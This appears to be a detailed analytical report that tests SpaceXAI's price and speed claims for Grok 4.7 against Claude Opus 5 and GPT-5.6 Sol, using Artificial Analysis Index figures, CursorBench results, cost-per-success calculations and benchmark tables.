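The weighting makes Grok's cost advantage over Sol look smaller. Artificial Analysis spent $2,352 to run the whole Index (version 4.3) on Grok 4.6 at high effort and $3,465 on Sol at max. Grok's total was 32% lower, but its weighted cost per task was only 7% lower, at $1.86 against $1.99. Grok's spending must have been concentrated in tests with few tasks and heavy weights. A customer who mostly asks short questions would save more than 7% by using Grok instead of Sol.

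### Grok 4.6 in the summer

Grok 4.7's predecessor, Grok 4.6, cost less per task than both rivals. Under the 4.1 series of the Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured $0.84 per task for Grok 4.6 in August, 59% less than the $2.03 for Opus 5 at max. Sol at max had cost $1.04 in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which made Grok 4.6 19% cheaper.

Sol's $1.04 per task was based on its July rates. After OpenAI's price cut on 21 August, the same tokens would have cost between $0.69 and $0.83, depending on how much of the bill was output. Even the top of that range is a cent below Grok 4.6's cost, so Grok had probably lost its cost advantage over Sol a month before Grok 4.7 came out.

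### Grok 4.7 on the Intelligence Index

Grok 4.7 cost more per task than Sol. In September, Digital Matters reported that Grok cost $3.74 per task at xhigh effort and $2.73 at high. Sol cost $1.99 at max effort, so Grok was 88% more expensive at xhigh and 37% more expensive at high. The Sol figure comes from version 4.3 of the Index and the Grok figures from version 4.3.2, but the revisions in between changed only how Artificial Analysis judges and rates the results of two tests, not the tasks themselves. Grok 4.6 at high effort cost $1.86 per task under both versions.

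Grok 4.7 at xhigh generated about 81,000 output tokens per task, compared with about 29,000 for Sol. Grok's output still cost less, at $0.49 per task compared with $0.58 for Sol, because its price per output token is lower. The remaining cost, mainly for input, was about $3.25 per task on Grok and $1.41 on Sol. Grok's price advantage is smallest on input.

If OpenAI restored Sol's July rates, the same tokens would cost between $2.49 and $2.98 per task. Sol at max would then cost about as much as Grok 4.7 at high and still less than Grok at xhigh.

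Grok compares better on cost with Opus 5. Under version 5 of the Index, Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort scored 35 and cost $7.77 per task. Artificial Analysis lists Opus 5 at max effort with a score of 44 and a cost of $11.82 per task, so Grok was 34% cheaper. At high effort, Grok also scored 35 and cost $6.18 per task, which is 48% less than Opus 5 and close to the advertised 50%.

Both sets of results come from version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Index. The Opus 5 results are from version 5.0.1. The results for SpaceXAI's models include tests added in version 5.0, which cover scientific work in a terminal and changes to open-source software. Version 5.0.1 regraded a physics test, which can change a model's score slightly but not what it cost to run.

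If both models had used the same number of tokens, in the agent's mix from the section on token prices, Grok would have cost 54% as much as Opus 5. The measured figure at xhigh was 66%. Grok may have used more tokens or passed its threshold for long prompts. Both models may also have had more of their input billed at the cached rate, which would bring their costs closer together because that rate is $0.50 for each. Over the whole run, Opus 5 received 9.33 billion input tokens and generated 128 million. Even if all the input had been billed at the cached rate, it would have made up 59% of the bill.

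Artificial Analysis lists no version 5 score or cost for OpenAI's Sol, which it now marks as deprecated, so the September figures are the best comparison between Sol and Grok 4.7 on the Index.

### CursorBench

The other main source of cost figures for all three models is CursorBench, which the research group Epoch AI describes as Cursor's internal evaluation suite for coding agents. The tasks come from real sessions in Cursor's coding software and are ambiguous requests that involve several files, such as finding a bug, planning a change or reviewing someone else's code. Cursor calculates the cost by applying each model's published prices for input, cache reads, cache writes and output to the tokens it used.

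Cursor has an interest in how Grok performs. Axios reported in July that Grok 4.5 was SpaceXAI's first release since acquiring Cursor, and that SpaceXAI had trained the model alongside Cursor. Cursor has disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data unintentionally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor says it removed the data for later models, so this should not affect Grok 4.7. However, SpaceXAI's access to Cursor may have helped it prepare Grok 4.7 better for the kind of work CursorBench tests than for other coding.

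On the older CursorBench 3.2, Grok 4.6 met the claim of half the price. Musk promoted the results on 21 August in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026). Grok 4.6 at xhigh scored 70.8% for $2.81 per task, Opus 5 at max scored 70.0% for $8.23, and Sol at max scored 67.2% for $5.69. Grok therefore cost 34% as much as Opus 5 and 49% as much as Sol. Using max effort for Opus 5 widened the price gap. At high effort, Opus 5 scored 66.7% for $3.91, less than half its cost at max.

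Grok lost much of this advantage in version 4.0, which added longer problems. The cost of Grok 4.6 at xhigh rose by 117%, to $6.10, while the costs of Opus 5 and Sol at max each rose by about 45%. This may be partly because longer jobs involve more cached input, which is no cheaper on Grok than on its rivals.

These are the version 4.0 results for Grok 4.7 and its two rivals, with the cost per task after each score:

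| Effort | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33.1%, $1.58 | 40.7%, $4.87 | 24.6%, $0.87 |
| Medium | 41.6%, $3.49 | 43.3%, $6.94 | 31.1%, $1.77 |
| High | 43.9%, $4.69 | 44.7%, $9.00 | 35.7%, $2.85 |
| Xhigh | 46.3%, $6.01 | 46.1%, $11.43 | 37.7%, $4.40 |
| Max | – | 46.6%, $11.95 | 41.7%, $8.23 |

Grok 4.7 at xhigh cost half as much as Opus 5 at max for practically the same score. The scores differed by 0.3 points, and Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful. Grok scored 4.6 points higher than Sol at max and cost 27% less.

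Sol's cost figures may be out of date. Cursor's changelog records price adjustments for several models, including the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, but none for Sol's August price cut. Cursor may have run version 4.0 after the cut and had nothing to adjust. If it used the July rates, Sol's cost at max would fall from $8.23 to between $5.49 and $6.58 at current rates. That is about the same as Grok at xhigh, but Sol would still score lower.

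Differences in token use help explain why Sol is cheaper on the Index and Grok is cheaper on CursorBench. On the Index, Grok 4.7 at xhigh generated 2.8 times as many output tokens as Sol at max. On CursorBench, it used only 1.6 times as many tokens by Cursor's count, which probably covers only output. Grok also took fewer steps there, 88 against Sol's 99, so it had fewer occasions to reread its earlier work. The Index covers many kinds of work besides coding, and its tests use different harnesses from CursorBench's.

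On version 4.1, Grok lost its cost advantage over Sol at the top settings. Cursor changed some of the instruction-following problems for this version and gave agents more time. Grok 4.7 at xhigh scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for Sol at max, but cost 34% more per task ($10.19 compared with $7.60). At high effort, Grok scored 46.0% for $6.88, still beating Sol at max on both score and cost. Cursor does not list Opus 5 on this version.

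Grok 4.7's cost at low effort also rose 73% on version 4.1, from $1.58 to $2.73, although the model took only two more steps and used slightly fewer tokens. Less effective caching could explain this. Since the cost of similar work can change this much between versions, a 10% or 20% gap between two models is weak evidence that one is cheaper.

### Opus 5 and Sol at lower effort

Customers do not have to run Opus 5 or Sol at max. If either could match Grok 4.7's score at a lower setting, it might also cost less.

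On CursorBench 4.0, neither Opus 5 nor Sol can match Grok 4.7's scores for less money. Opus 5 at xhigh comes within 0.2 points of Grok's best score, but it costs $11.43 per task, only a little less than at max. At medium, Opus 5 scores slightly below Grok at high and costs $2.25 more. At low, it scores slightly below Grok at medium and costs $1.38 more. Sol does not reach Grok's best score at any setting. Sol's best score is almost the same as Grok's at medium, where Grok costs $3.49 per task. That is well below Sol's cost at max, even if Cursor's figure for Sol needs adjusting for the price cut.

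Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, came closer to Grok on cost. At medium effort it scored 46.8% for $7.05 per task, 17% more than Grok cost at xhigh and 41% less than Opus 5 cost at max. Fable's input and output rates are much higher than Grok's, but it took 63 steps compared with Grok's 88. Anthropic customers who wanted this level of performance had little reason to pay for Opus 5 at max, so Grok's real saving was about 15% rather than about half.

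SpaceXAI's claim to be at the frontier of price and performance also depends on which models it charted. Grok 4.7 offers the best scores for the money among the five models in the launch chart, at least around its own price levels. But the chart omitted GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.6 model. At max effort, Luna scored 35.9% for $1.03, which means it scored higher and cost less than Grok 4.7 at low effort.

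On the Intelligence Index, Sol does offer a saving at lower effort, at least compared with Grok 4.6. Under version 4.3, these were the Artificial Analysis results:

| Effort | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 34, $0.26 | 35, $0.48 |
| Medium | 39, $0.50 | 43, $1.50 |
| High | 42, $0.81 | 44, $1.86 |
| Xhigh | 44, $1.18 | 44, $2.32 |
| Max | 47, $1.99 | – |

Sol at xhigh matched Grok 4.6's best score for 37% less than Grok 4.6 at high. Grok 4.7 at low effort might narrow this gap, since in November it matched Grok 4.6 at xhigh for 38% less. Applying that reduction to Grok 4.6's $2.32 at xhigh gives about $1.44, still more than Sol's $1.18. This is only an estimate, because the 38% figure comes from a later version of the Index. For a customer satisfied with a score of 47, Sol at max cost little more than half as much as Grok 4.7 at xhigh.

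Opus 5 is harder to judge because Artificial Analysis gives it a version 5 score only at max effort. On CursorBench 4.0, Opus 5 cost 41% as much at low effort as at max, and 58% as much at medium. If the same proportions held on the Index, it would cost about $4.80 per task at low and $6.90 at medium. Grok 4.7 scored 35 at high effort for $6.18 per task. Opus 5 at low effort would at least match that score for less money if it scored no more than nine points below its 44 at max. Its CursorBench score fell by about six percentage points from max to low, but the drop on the Index may be different.

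### Cost per success

Cost per task includes failed attempts but does not show how many there were. Cost per success reflects the failure rate because it is the cost per task divided by the success rate. The Index score cannot serve as the success rate because it combines several kinds of result. CursorBench scores are closer to a success rate, though Cursor may give partial credit for some tasks.

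If those scores are treated as success rates, Grok 4.7 at xhigh costs about $13 per success ($6.01 ÷ 0.463), compared with $25.60 for Opus 5 at max and $19.70 for Sol at max. Grok's advantage over Sol is larger per success than per task because Sol fails more often.

*Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), a report by the investment data company PitchBook, uses the same method but assumes that every model needs 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens per attempt. An attempt then costs $0.19 on Grok 4.5 and $0.66 on Sol at its July rates. Grok 4.7 would also cost $0.19, because it has the same token prices as Grok 4.5. Because the token counts are fixed, the calculation doesn't reflect the heavy token use that made Grok 4.7 more expensive than Sol on the Index.

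PitchBook also adds a cost of $17 for failures in its main comparison, to cover more than the tokens. Such a cost can reverse the ranking. The table applies $17 to every failed attempt on CursorBench 4.0, using this formula:

cost per success = (cost per task + failure rate × $17) ÷ success rate

| Model and effort | Tokens only | With $17 per failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, low | $4.77 | $39.13 |
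| Grok 4.7, medium | $8.39 | $32.25 |
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | $12.98 | $32.70 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | $11.97 | $36.73 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | $25.64 | $45.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | $3.54 | $55.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | $7.98 | $38.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | $19.74 | $43.50 |

Sol at low effort is the cheapest option on tokens alone, but it fails about three times for every success, so it becomes the most expensive once each failure is counted as a $17 cost. On that basis, Grok 4.7 costs about $32 at both medium and xhigh effort, less than any Opus 5 or Sol setting in the table. The $17 is only an illustration, since the cost of a failure varies from job to job.

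Retrying may also help less than these figures assume. Two attempts with Grok 4.7 at xhigh cost $12.02, about as much as one with Opus 5 at max. If the attempts were independent, Grok would solve 71% of the tasks at least once. If it always failed on the same tasks, the share would stay at 46%. The true figure probably lies in between, since a model fails some tasks because they are beyond its ability and others because of a chance mistake.

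The customer also has to recognise a failure before trying again. Automated tests can catch failures cheaply in some code, but they miss errors that nobody wrote a test for. A legal brief or financial model may need an expert to read every attempt, and an hour of that expert's time can easily cost more than the $6 difference between Grok 4.7 at xhigh and Opus 5 at max.

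## How fast Grok 4.7 is

Users wait longer for answers from Grok 4.7 than from its rivals, and it does not generate text twice as fast as they do. In November, Artificial Analysis estimated that it took 25.0 minutes per Intelligence Index task at xhigh effort, about the same as Opus 5 at max. Grok 4.6 finished tasks in half the time Opus 5 took, but Grok 4.7 lost that lead because it generated about twice as much text.

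### Three measures of speed

Output speed is the number of tokens a customer receives per second. Time to first answer token is the wait before the answer begins, including any hidden reasoning. Time per task is the number of output tokens a model needs for an average Index task, divided by its output speed.

A model can lead on one of these measures and trail on another. Around the end of October, Artificial Analysis listed Sol at max effort at 102 tokens per second and SpaceXAI's older Grok 4.5 at 60. But Sol's answers took 91.6 seconds to begin, and Grok 4.5's took 10.8. The time for an answer of 500 tokens is the wait plus the time to generate it:

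Sol: 91.6 + 500 ÷ 102 = 96.5 seconds

Grok 4.5: 10.8 + 500 ÷ 60 = 19.2 seconds

GPT-5.6 Sol generated text 70% faster than Grok 4.7 but took five times as long to finish. It would finish before Grok 4.7 only if the answer were longer than about 11,800 tokens.

In long jobs, the total number of tokens matters more. A model that generates 100,000 tokens at 100 per second takes almost 17 minutes, while one that generates only 40,000 at half that speed takes about 13.

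Artificial Analysis changed its method on 3 November, so measurements from before and after that date are not comparable. It used to measure output speed only after generation had begun, on prompts of about 10,000 tokens. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, output speed now covers the whole request, including the wait, and is averaged across several kinds of work, including agent jobs. The company also now times the wait directly instead of estimating it from a model's typical amount of reasoning.

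### Output speed

The table below uses figures for Grok 4.6, which SpaceXAI says runs at the same speed as Grok 4.7. The late-summer figures come from *Model Comparison*, a page on the aggregator site LLMBase, and the others come from Artificial Analysis.

| Period | Grok 4.6 | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Late summer | 62 tokens/s (high) | Opus 5 at max: 59 |
| September | 59 tokens/s (high) | Sol at max: 65 |
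| November, new method | 78 tokens/s (xhigh) | Opus 5 at max: 77 |

Grok 4.6 was at most a few tokens per second faster than Opus 5 and slightly slower than Sol. Two other measurements were lower, at 55 tokens per second at xhigh in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5* and a median of 53 from the reseller OpenRouter.

Effort barely affects output speed. In November, Opus 5 ranged from 72 to 78 tokens per second across its five effort settings, and Grok 4.6 from 72 to 87 across its four. Speed can change much more over time. Sol at max effort went from 65 tokens per second in September to 102 around the end of October, both measured with the old method.

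Artificial Analysis' November overview of SpaceXAI's models gives Grok 4.7's waits and task times but not its output speed. The task times allow a rough check. At 78 tokens per second, Grok 4.7 would produce 117,000 output tokens in a 25.0-minute task. That is plausible, because it generated about 81,000 per task in September and the Index has since moved to more demanding tasks. If it still generated 81,000, its speed would be only 54 tokens per second. To run at twice Opus 5's speed, it would have to generate about 231,000 tokens per task, nearly three times the September count.

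Quartz (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI put Grok 4.5's speed at 80 tokens per second. Even if Grok 4.7 reached that speed, its rivals would have to run at 40 tokens per second for the slogan to be true.

### The wait before an answer

These are the average waits in seconds that Artificial Analysis measured in November, using each developer's own service:

| Effort | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
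|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.6 | 7.6 | 2.8 | – |
| Medium | – | 14.9 | 5.6 | – |
| High | 41.7 | 15.8 | 9.3 | – |
| Xhigh | 62.9 | 29.0 | 14.1 | – |
| Max | – | – | 22.9 | 40.4 |

With each model at its highest setting, Grok 4.7 took 2.7 times as long as Opus 5 to begin its answer, and 56% longer than Sol. At low effort, Grok 4.7 took about as long as Opus 5 at xhigh. Someone asking short questions would notice the wait more than any difference in output speed.

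The wait for Grok 4.7 was also more than twice as long as for Grok 4.6 at both high and xhigh. SpaceXAI's statement that the two models run at the same speed can therefore apply only to output speed. The wait is probably longer because Grok 4.7 reasons for longer before it answers. At 78 tokens per second, it could generate nearly 5,000 reasoning tokens in 63 seconds.

Sol's wait also depends on the provider. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists 43.5 seconds on Microsoft Azure and 54.8 seconds on Amazon Bedrock, both still shorter than Grok 4.7's wait at xhigh. Sol's earlier figure of 91.6 seconds came from the old method, so comparing it with Grok 4.7's 62.9 seconds would wrongly suggest that Grok answers sooner.

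Grok 4.7 was also somewhat less reliable. In November, 1.5% of requests at xhigh and 1.6% at high failed on SpaceXAI's side, compared with 0.0% for Grok 4.6 and Sol. Customers have to resend failed requests, which adds to their wait.

### Time per task

Time per task combines output speed with the amount of text a model generates, so it is the best of the three measures for agent work. The November results were:

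| Model and effort | Index score | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 35 | 25.0 |
| Grok 4.7, high | 35 | 20.5 |
| Grok 4.7, low | 31 | 10.3 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 31 | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 44 | 25.5 |

Grok 4.6 and Opus 5 generated text at nearly the same speed, but Grok 4.6 took about half as long because it wrote about half as much. Multiplying speed by time gives about 58,000 output tokens per task for Grok 4.6 and 118,000 for Opus 5. If Grok 4.7 runs at Grok 4.6's speed, it writes about as much as Opus 5 and takes about as long.

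The half-minute difference between Grok 4.7 at xhigh and Opus 5 is too small to matter, because the time per task varies with how fast the service is running. At another time, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.6 at 70 tokens per second and 13.9 minutes per task, 12% longer than in the table, even though it used almost the same number of tokens.

Grok 4.7 at high effort was 20% faster than Opus 5 at max, but customers can lower the effort on Opus 5 too. In July, Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, and it took 36.2 minutes per task at max and 25.7 at high. If the ratio were the same on the Index, Opus 5 at high would take about 18 minutes, slightly less than Grok 4.7 at high.

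The Briefcase results also suggest that Grok 4.6 was quick because it took fewer turns. It needed about 53 per project, while Opus 5 averaged 103 at max and 76 at high for the same kind of project. Opus 5 took 20 or 21 seconds per turn at both settings, so nearly all the time it saved at high came from taking fewer turns. At that pace, Grok 4.6 would have finished in about 19 minutes, roughly half of Opus 5's time at max.

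The September token counts and speeds allow an estimated comparison with Sol. Sol at max generated about 29,000 output tokens per Index task, which takes 7.4 minutes at 65 tokens per second. Grok 4.7 at xhigh generated 81,000, which takes 22.9 minutes at the 59 tokens per second measured for Grok 4.6. By this estimate, Grok 4.7 took about three times as long as Sol, not counting the waits. To finish in half of Sol's time, it would have needed to generate more than 360 tokens per second.

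Grok 4.7 takes less time at lower effort settings. Its high setting scored the same as xhigh in 18% less time, and its low setting matched Grok 4.6's xhigh score in 17% less time.

### What "twice as fast" would have to mean

For the claim to hold on output speed, rivals would have to generate about 39 tokens per second, half of Grok 4.6's speed in November. Opus 5 generated 77, and Sol was slightly faster than Grok 4.6 in September, the month of the launch. The claim also fails on waiting time, which is longer for Grok 4.7 than for both rivals at their highest settings.

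Grok 4.7 completes a task more than twice as fast as Opus 5 only when Grok runs at low effort and Opus 5 at max. At those settings, Grok takes 10.3 minutes and scores 31, while Opus 5 takes 25.5 minutes and scores 44. The slogan is probably not based on the low setting, because SpaceXAI's launch table showed Grok 4.7 at xhigh on nearly every test.

The claim fits Grok 4.6 much better. At xhigh, Grok 4.6 finished an Index task in just under half the time Opus 5 took at max. SpaceXAI has not said how it arrived at the figure, but it may have carried over a comparison like this one. The comparison does not hold for Grok 4.7, which took twice as long per task as Grok 4.6.

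### The fast variants

SpaceXAI says Grok 4.7's fast variant generates output at twice the standard speed, for twice the price. At launch, the company gave no figure in tokens per second, and Franzen found no independent measurements. Artificial Analysis tests models through public interfaces, but SpaceXAI sells the fast variant only in Cursor and Grok Build.

If the advertised speedup is accurate, the fast variant would generate about 156 tokens per second, twice as many as standard Opus 5. An Index task at xhigh would take about 12.5 minutes, roughly as long as Grok 4.6 took at its standard speed. If the wait consists almost entirely of reasoning, it would fall to about 31 seconds, still longer than Opus 5's 22.9 seconds at max. The fast variant could therefore be "twice as fast" as Opus 5, but not at half the price, because with the same token use a task would cost about $15.50, 31% more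 than on standard Opus 5.

The time saved on a real job would be smaller, because an agent also waits for its tools, and Artificial Analysis leaves that time out of its speed measurements. Grok 4.7 averaged 88 steps per job at xhigh on CursorBench 4.0. If a job of that length needed 25 minutes of model time and each step added five seconds for running a program or opening a file, the tools would add about seven minutes. The fast variant would cut the total from about 32 minutes to 20, making the job 1.6 times as fast at twice the price.

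The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that many of its engineers would give up a little quality for the fast mode of an earlier Opus model, which ran 2.5 times as fast as the standard mode at six times the price. They said the speed helped them stay absorbed in their work.

No independent measurements of the fast modes of Opus 5 and Sol are available, but their stated speeds of up to about 2.5 times standard are a larger increase than Grok's 2 times. At the November speeds, these multiples would give about 193 tokens per second for fast Opus 5 and 156 for fast Grok. At the September speeds, they would give up to 163 for fast Sol and 118 for fast Grok.

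## The remaining performance gap

Grok 4.7 performs about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It is far ahead in office, legal and electrical engineering work, but probably behind in scientific research and reading long documents. On the Intelligence Index in November, Grok 4.7 scored 35 and Claude Opus 5 scored 44, although the two are almost level on long office projects.

### Grok 4.7 and Sol in the launch table

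The launch table published by SpaceXAI compares Grok 4.7 with Sol on seven tests. One is CursorBench, where Grok leads by 4.6 points. These are the other six:

| Test | Type of work | Grok 4.7, xhigh | GPT-5.6 Sol, max |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long office projects | 1,657 | 1,487 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 19.6% | 2.5% |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0% | 39.4% |
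| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long command-line tasks | 38.0% | 37.3% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering | 71.0% (at high effort) | 72.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 60.5% |

The AA-Briefcase scores are Elo ratings, and the rest are percentages. Artificial Analysis created AA-Briefcase and keeps its tasks private. The legal tasks come from Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers. HealthBench comes from OpenAI, which also develops Sol and so knows that family of tests well. SpaceXAI describes EEBench and DeepSWE only by their field, and it does not say who ran any of the tests.

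The Terminal-Bench result is effectively a tie. The test has 66 tasks, so Grok's lead of 0.7 points is less than half a task. Sol's leads on DeepSWE and HealthBench Professional are also small. Grok's three large leads are more informative, especially the one on AA-Briefcase, because an independent company designed that test and controls access to it.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes 91 tasks from four simulated projects that each last several weeks, in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. The agent must search thousands of files for relevant information and produce a spreadsheet, slide deck or memo. Artificial Analysis checks the result against a list of requirements, then compares its analysis and presentation with another model's work. Because the agent doesn't have to build on its earlier submissions, the test does not measure whether a model can keep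 a project going for weeks.

A difference in Elo can be converted into an expected share of wins:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

AA-Briefcase uses the usual Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Grok's 170-point lead over Sol implies that judges would prefer its work on about 73% of such projects, from 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−170/400)). This is approximate because the rating also includes the share of requirements each model met, which is not a head-to-head comparison.

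Grok's legal score of 19.6% is low, but it is almost eight times Sol's. Artificial Analysis's version of the legal benchmark has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. A model earns credit for a task only if its work meets every criterion and contains no serious fabrications. SpaceXAI's figures seem to come from 120 tasks too, since the scores for Sol, Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 correspond to exactly 3, 8 and 19 tasks out of that number.

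All-or-nothing grading turns modest differences in reliability into large differences in score. Suppose each task had 20 independent criteria. A model that met each one 92% of the time would pass about 19% of the tasks, but at 83% it would pass only 2.4%. Those results are close to Grok's and Sol's. Sol's work may therefore be much better than one would guess from its 2.5% score, but a lawyer would have to correct something in nearly all of it, and in about four in five of Grok's tasks.

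SpaceXAI also published Elo ratings for GDPval, an OpenAI set of work tasks from 44 occupations. It compared Grok 4.7, at 1,695, with OpenAI's more expensive GPT-6 Astra, at 1,542, but did not include Sol. The difference implies that Grok would win about 71% of comparisons with Astra. Astra scores higher on the Intelligence Index, so Grok's lead in office work does not extend to all other tasks.

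### How fair the table is

The effort settings in the table do not favour Grok 4.7 over its outside rivals. Sol and Fable 5.1 ran at max, their highest setting, and Grok 4.7 ran at xhigh, its highest, except on DeepSWE. SpaceXAI does not explain the exception.

The table compares Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high, which could exaggerate the improvement between versions. The difference in settings probably had little effect, because Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.6 the same score, 44, at both settings on the September version of the Index.

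SpaceXAI's choice of rivals is a bigger problem. Its score table leaves out Opus 5, the model that Musk expected Grok 4.7 to match, although SpaceXAI had CursorBench results for Opus 5 and showed them in a chart on the same page. The table does include Claude Fable 5.1, which beats Grok 4.7 on four of the seven tests, so SpaceXAI did not simply avoid stronger models. But Fable costs five times as much per input token as Grok, so losing to it is easier to excuse than losing to Opus 5, which is closer in price.

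The choice of tests also favours Grok. The Intelligence Index had ten parts at the time, and SpaceXAI reported results for AA-Briefcase, Terminal-Bench and some version of GDPval. It left out the tests of factual knowledge, physics and long documents. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* lists scores of only 17% for Grok 4.6 on both the physics test, CritPt, and the document test, GDP.pdf. SpaceXAI also left out at least one test on which Grok does well. Grok 4.6 had scored 67% on AutomationBench, which covers workflows in business software.

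The individual scores hold up better. Artificial Analysis has measured some of the same models on the same tests:

| Test and model | SpaceXAI's table | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| **Terminal-Bench 4.0** | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57.9% | 52.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 20.3% | 21% |
| **AA-Briefcase v1.1** | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,487 | 1,479 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,678 | 1,669 |

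SpaceXAI listed a lower Terminal-Bench score for Sol than the 40% Artificial Analysis measured, but a higher one for Fable, so there is no sign that it understated its rivals' scores. The 40% would put Sol slightly ahead of Grok 4.7, which is another reason to treat that result as a tie. The AA-Briefcase ratings differ by less than ten points, probably because Elo ratings shift as new models join the comparison.

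No independent scores are available for Grok 4.7 on EEBench, DeepSWE or HealthBench Professional. Grok's 24.6-point lead in electrical engineering is therefore the least certain of its three large leads. It is too large to be due to chance on a test of any reasonable size, but it could depend on the harness or on how closely Grok's training resembled the test.

### Opus 5 and the Intelligence Index

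In August, Grok seemed to have almost caught up with Opus 5. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reported that Musk had shared a post showing the two models tied for first place with 59 points on Artificial Analysis' Agentic Index, which ranks models on agent work. On the broader Intelligence Index, Opus 5 led by only two points.

The models' scores differed more on harder tests. Grok 4.6 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 17.2% at xhigh on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which replaced version 2.1 in the Index. By November, Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 had grown to 13 points.

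Grok 4.7 scored four points more than Grok 4.6, which closed about a third of that lead. Artificial Analysis lists 44, Opus 5's score, as the median for models in the same broad price class. Grok 4.7 is also in that class and scored well below the median.

The November overview by Artificial Analysis gives only total scores for Grok 4.7, but the weights of the Index help to locate the gap. Raschka (2026), who records Index scores in an online gallery of language models, lists the weights for version 5. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter. AA-Briefcase alone counts for 15%, after a conversion that turns its Elo rating into a score between 0 and 1:

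AA-Briefcase score = (Elo − 500) ÷ 2,000

AA-Briefcase adds 8.7 points to Grok 4.7's Index score at its launch rating of 1,657, and about the same to Opus 5's at the 1,653 Artificial Analysis gave it in December. Grok's rating has probably fallen a few points since launch. Opus 5 was fifteenth and last on the December leaderboard, and Grok 4.7 was not listed, although a rating of 1,657 would have placed it above Opus 5. Sol and Fable had each fallen by eight or nine points since SpaceXAI published its table. The same drop would put Grok at about 1,648, just below Opus 5.

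Opus 5's nine-point lead must therefore come from the other 85% of the Index. Grok 4.7 scored about 26 of those 85 points, or 31%, and Opus 5 scored about 35, or 42%. No single test is likely to explain the difference, because even on the tests with the most weight, 15% each, Opus 5 would have to lead by 60 percentage points to gain nine points on the Index.

Grok 4.6's results are the best indication of where Grok 4.7 loses points. The table shows how much each test contributed to Grok 4.6's total at xhigh effort, calculated from Artificial Analysis's scores and Raschka's weights. It also gives Sol's score at max effort where available.

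| Test | Weight | Grok 4.6 score | Points for Grok 4.6 | Sol score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 1,538 | 7.8 | 1,479 |
| AutomationBench (business software) | 5% | 67% | 3.4 | 60% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 17% | 0.9 | 27% |
| FrontierCode (software projects) | 15% | 20% | 3.0 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 10% | 17% | 1.7 | 40% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 3% | 0.4 | 22% |
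| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 56% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 46% | 4.6 | – |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding invented answers | 5% | 60% | 3.0 | – |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 22% | 2.2 | – |

The points add up to the published score of 31. Grok 4.6 earned a quarter of them from office projects and almost none from scientific research. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks written by specialists, so 3% is about two tasks.

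If the scores in SpaceXAI's launch table are right, two tests account for about three of the four Index points that Grok 4.7 gained over Grok 4.6, with 0.9 from AA-Briefcase and 2.1 from Terminal-Bench 4.0. The other tests, which make up 75% of the Index, added only about one point in total. Grok 4.7 could have improved a lot on one of them and declined on another, but the simplest explanation is that it shares most of Grok 4.6's weaknesses, including in scientific research.

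The same calculation gives a rough comparison with Sol, which has no total score on this version of the Index. Sol earns 24.6 Index points on the six tests for which it has scores. On the same six, Grok 4.7 earns about 21 if it matches Grok 4.6 on the four tests for which it has no result, or about 22 if all the unexplained improvement came from those four. Sol would need another 10.4 points from the remaining tests to reach Grok 4.7's total of 35. Grok 4.6 earned 12.8 on those tests, so Sol would probably finish level with Grok 4.7 or slightly ahead.

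Artificial Analysis's September scores by field show a similar division. At high effort, Grok 4.6 was two points ahead of Sol in law and one ahead in economics, but two behind in strategy and operations and four behind in engineering. The engineering score includes physics and command-line work, so it is consistent with Grok's lead on EEBench, which covers a single branch of engineering.

### Factual knowledge and invented answers

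Grok 4.7 hallucinates somewhat less often than Grok 4.6, but SpaceXAI's larger base model did not improve factual recall on the AA-Omniscience test. Cross reports Artificial Analysis' launch figures, which give Grok 4.7 an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 29%, compared with 48% and 34% for Grok 4.6.

Cross takes the 29% to mean that Grok 4.7 produces false information nearly one time in three. But Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate differently:

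hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

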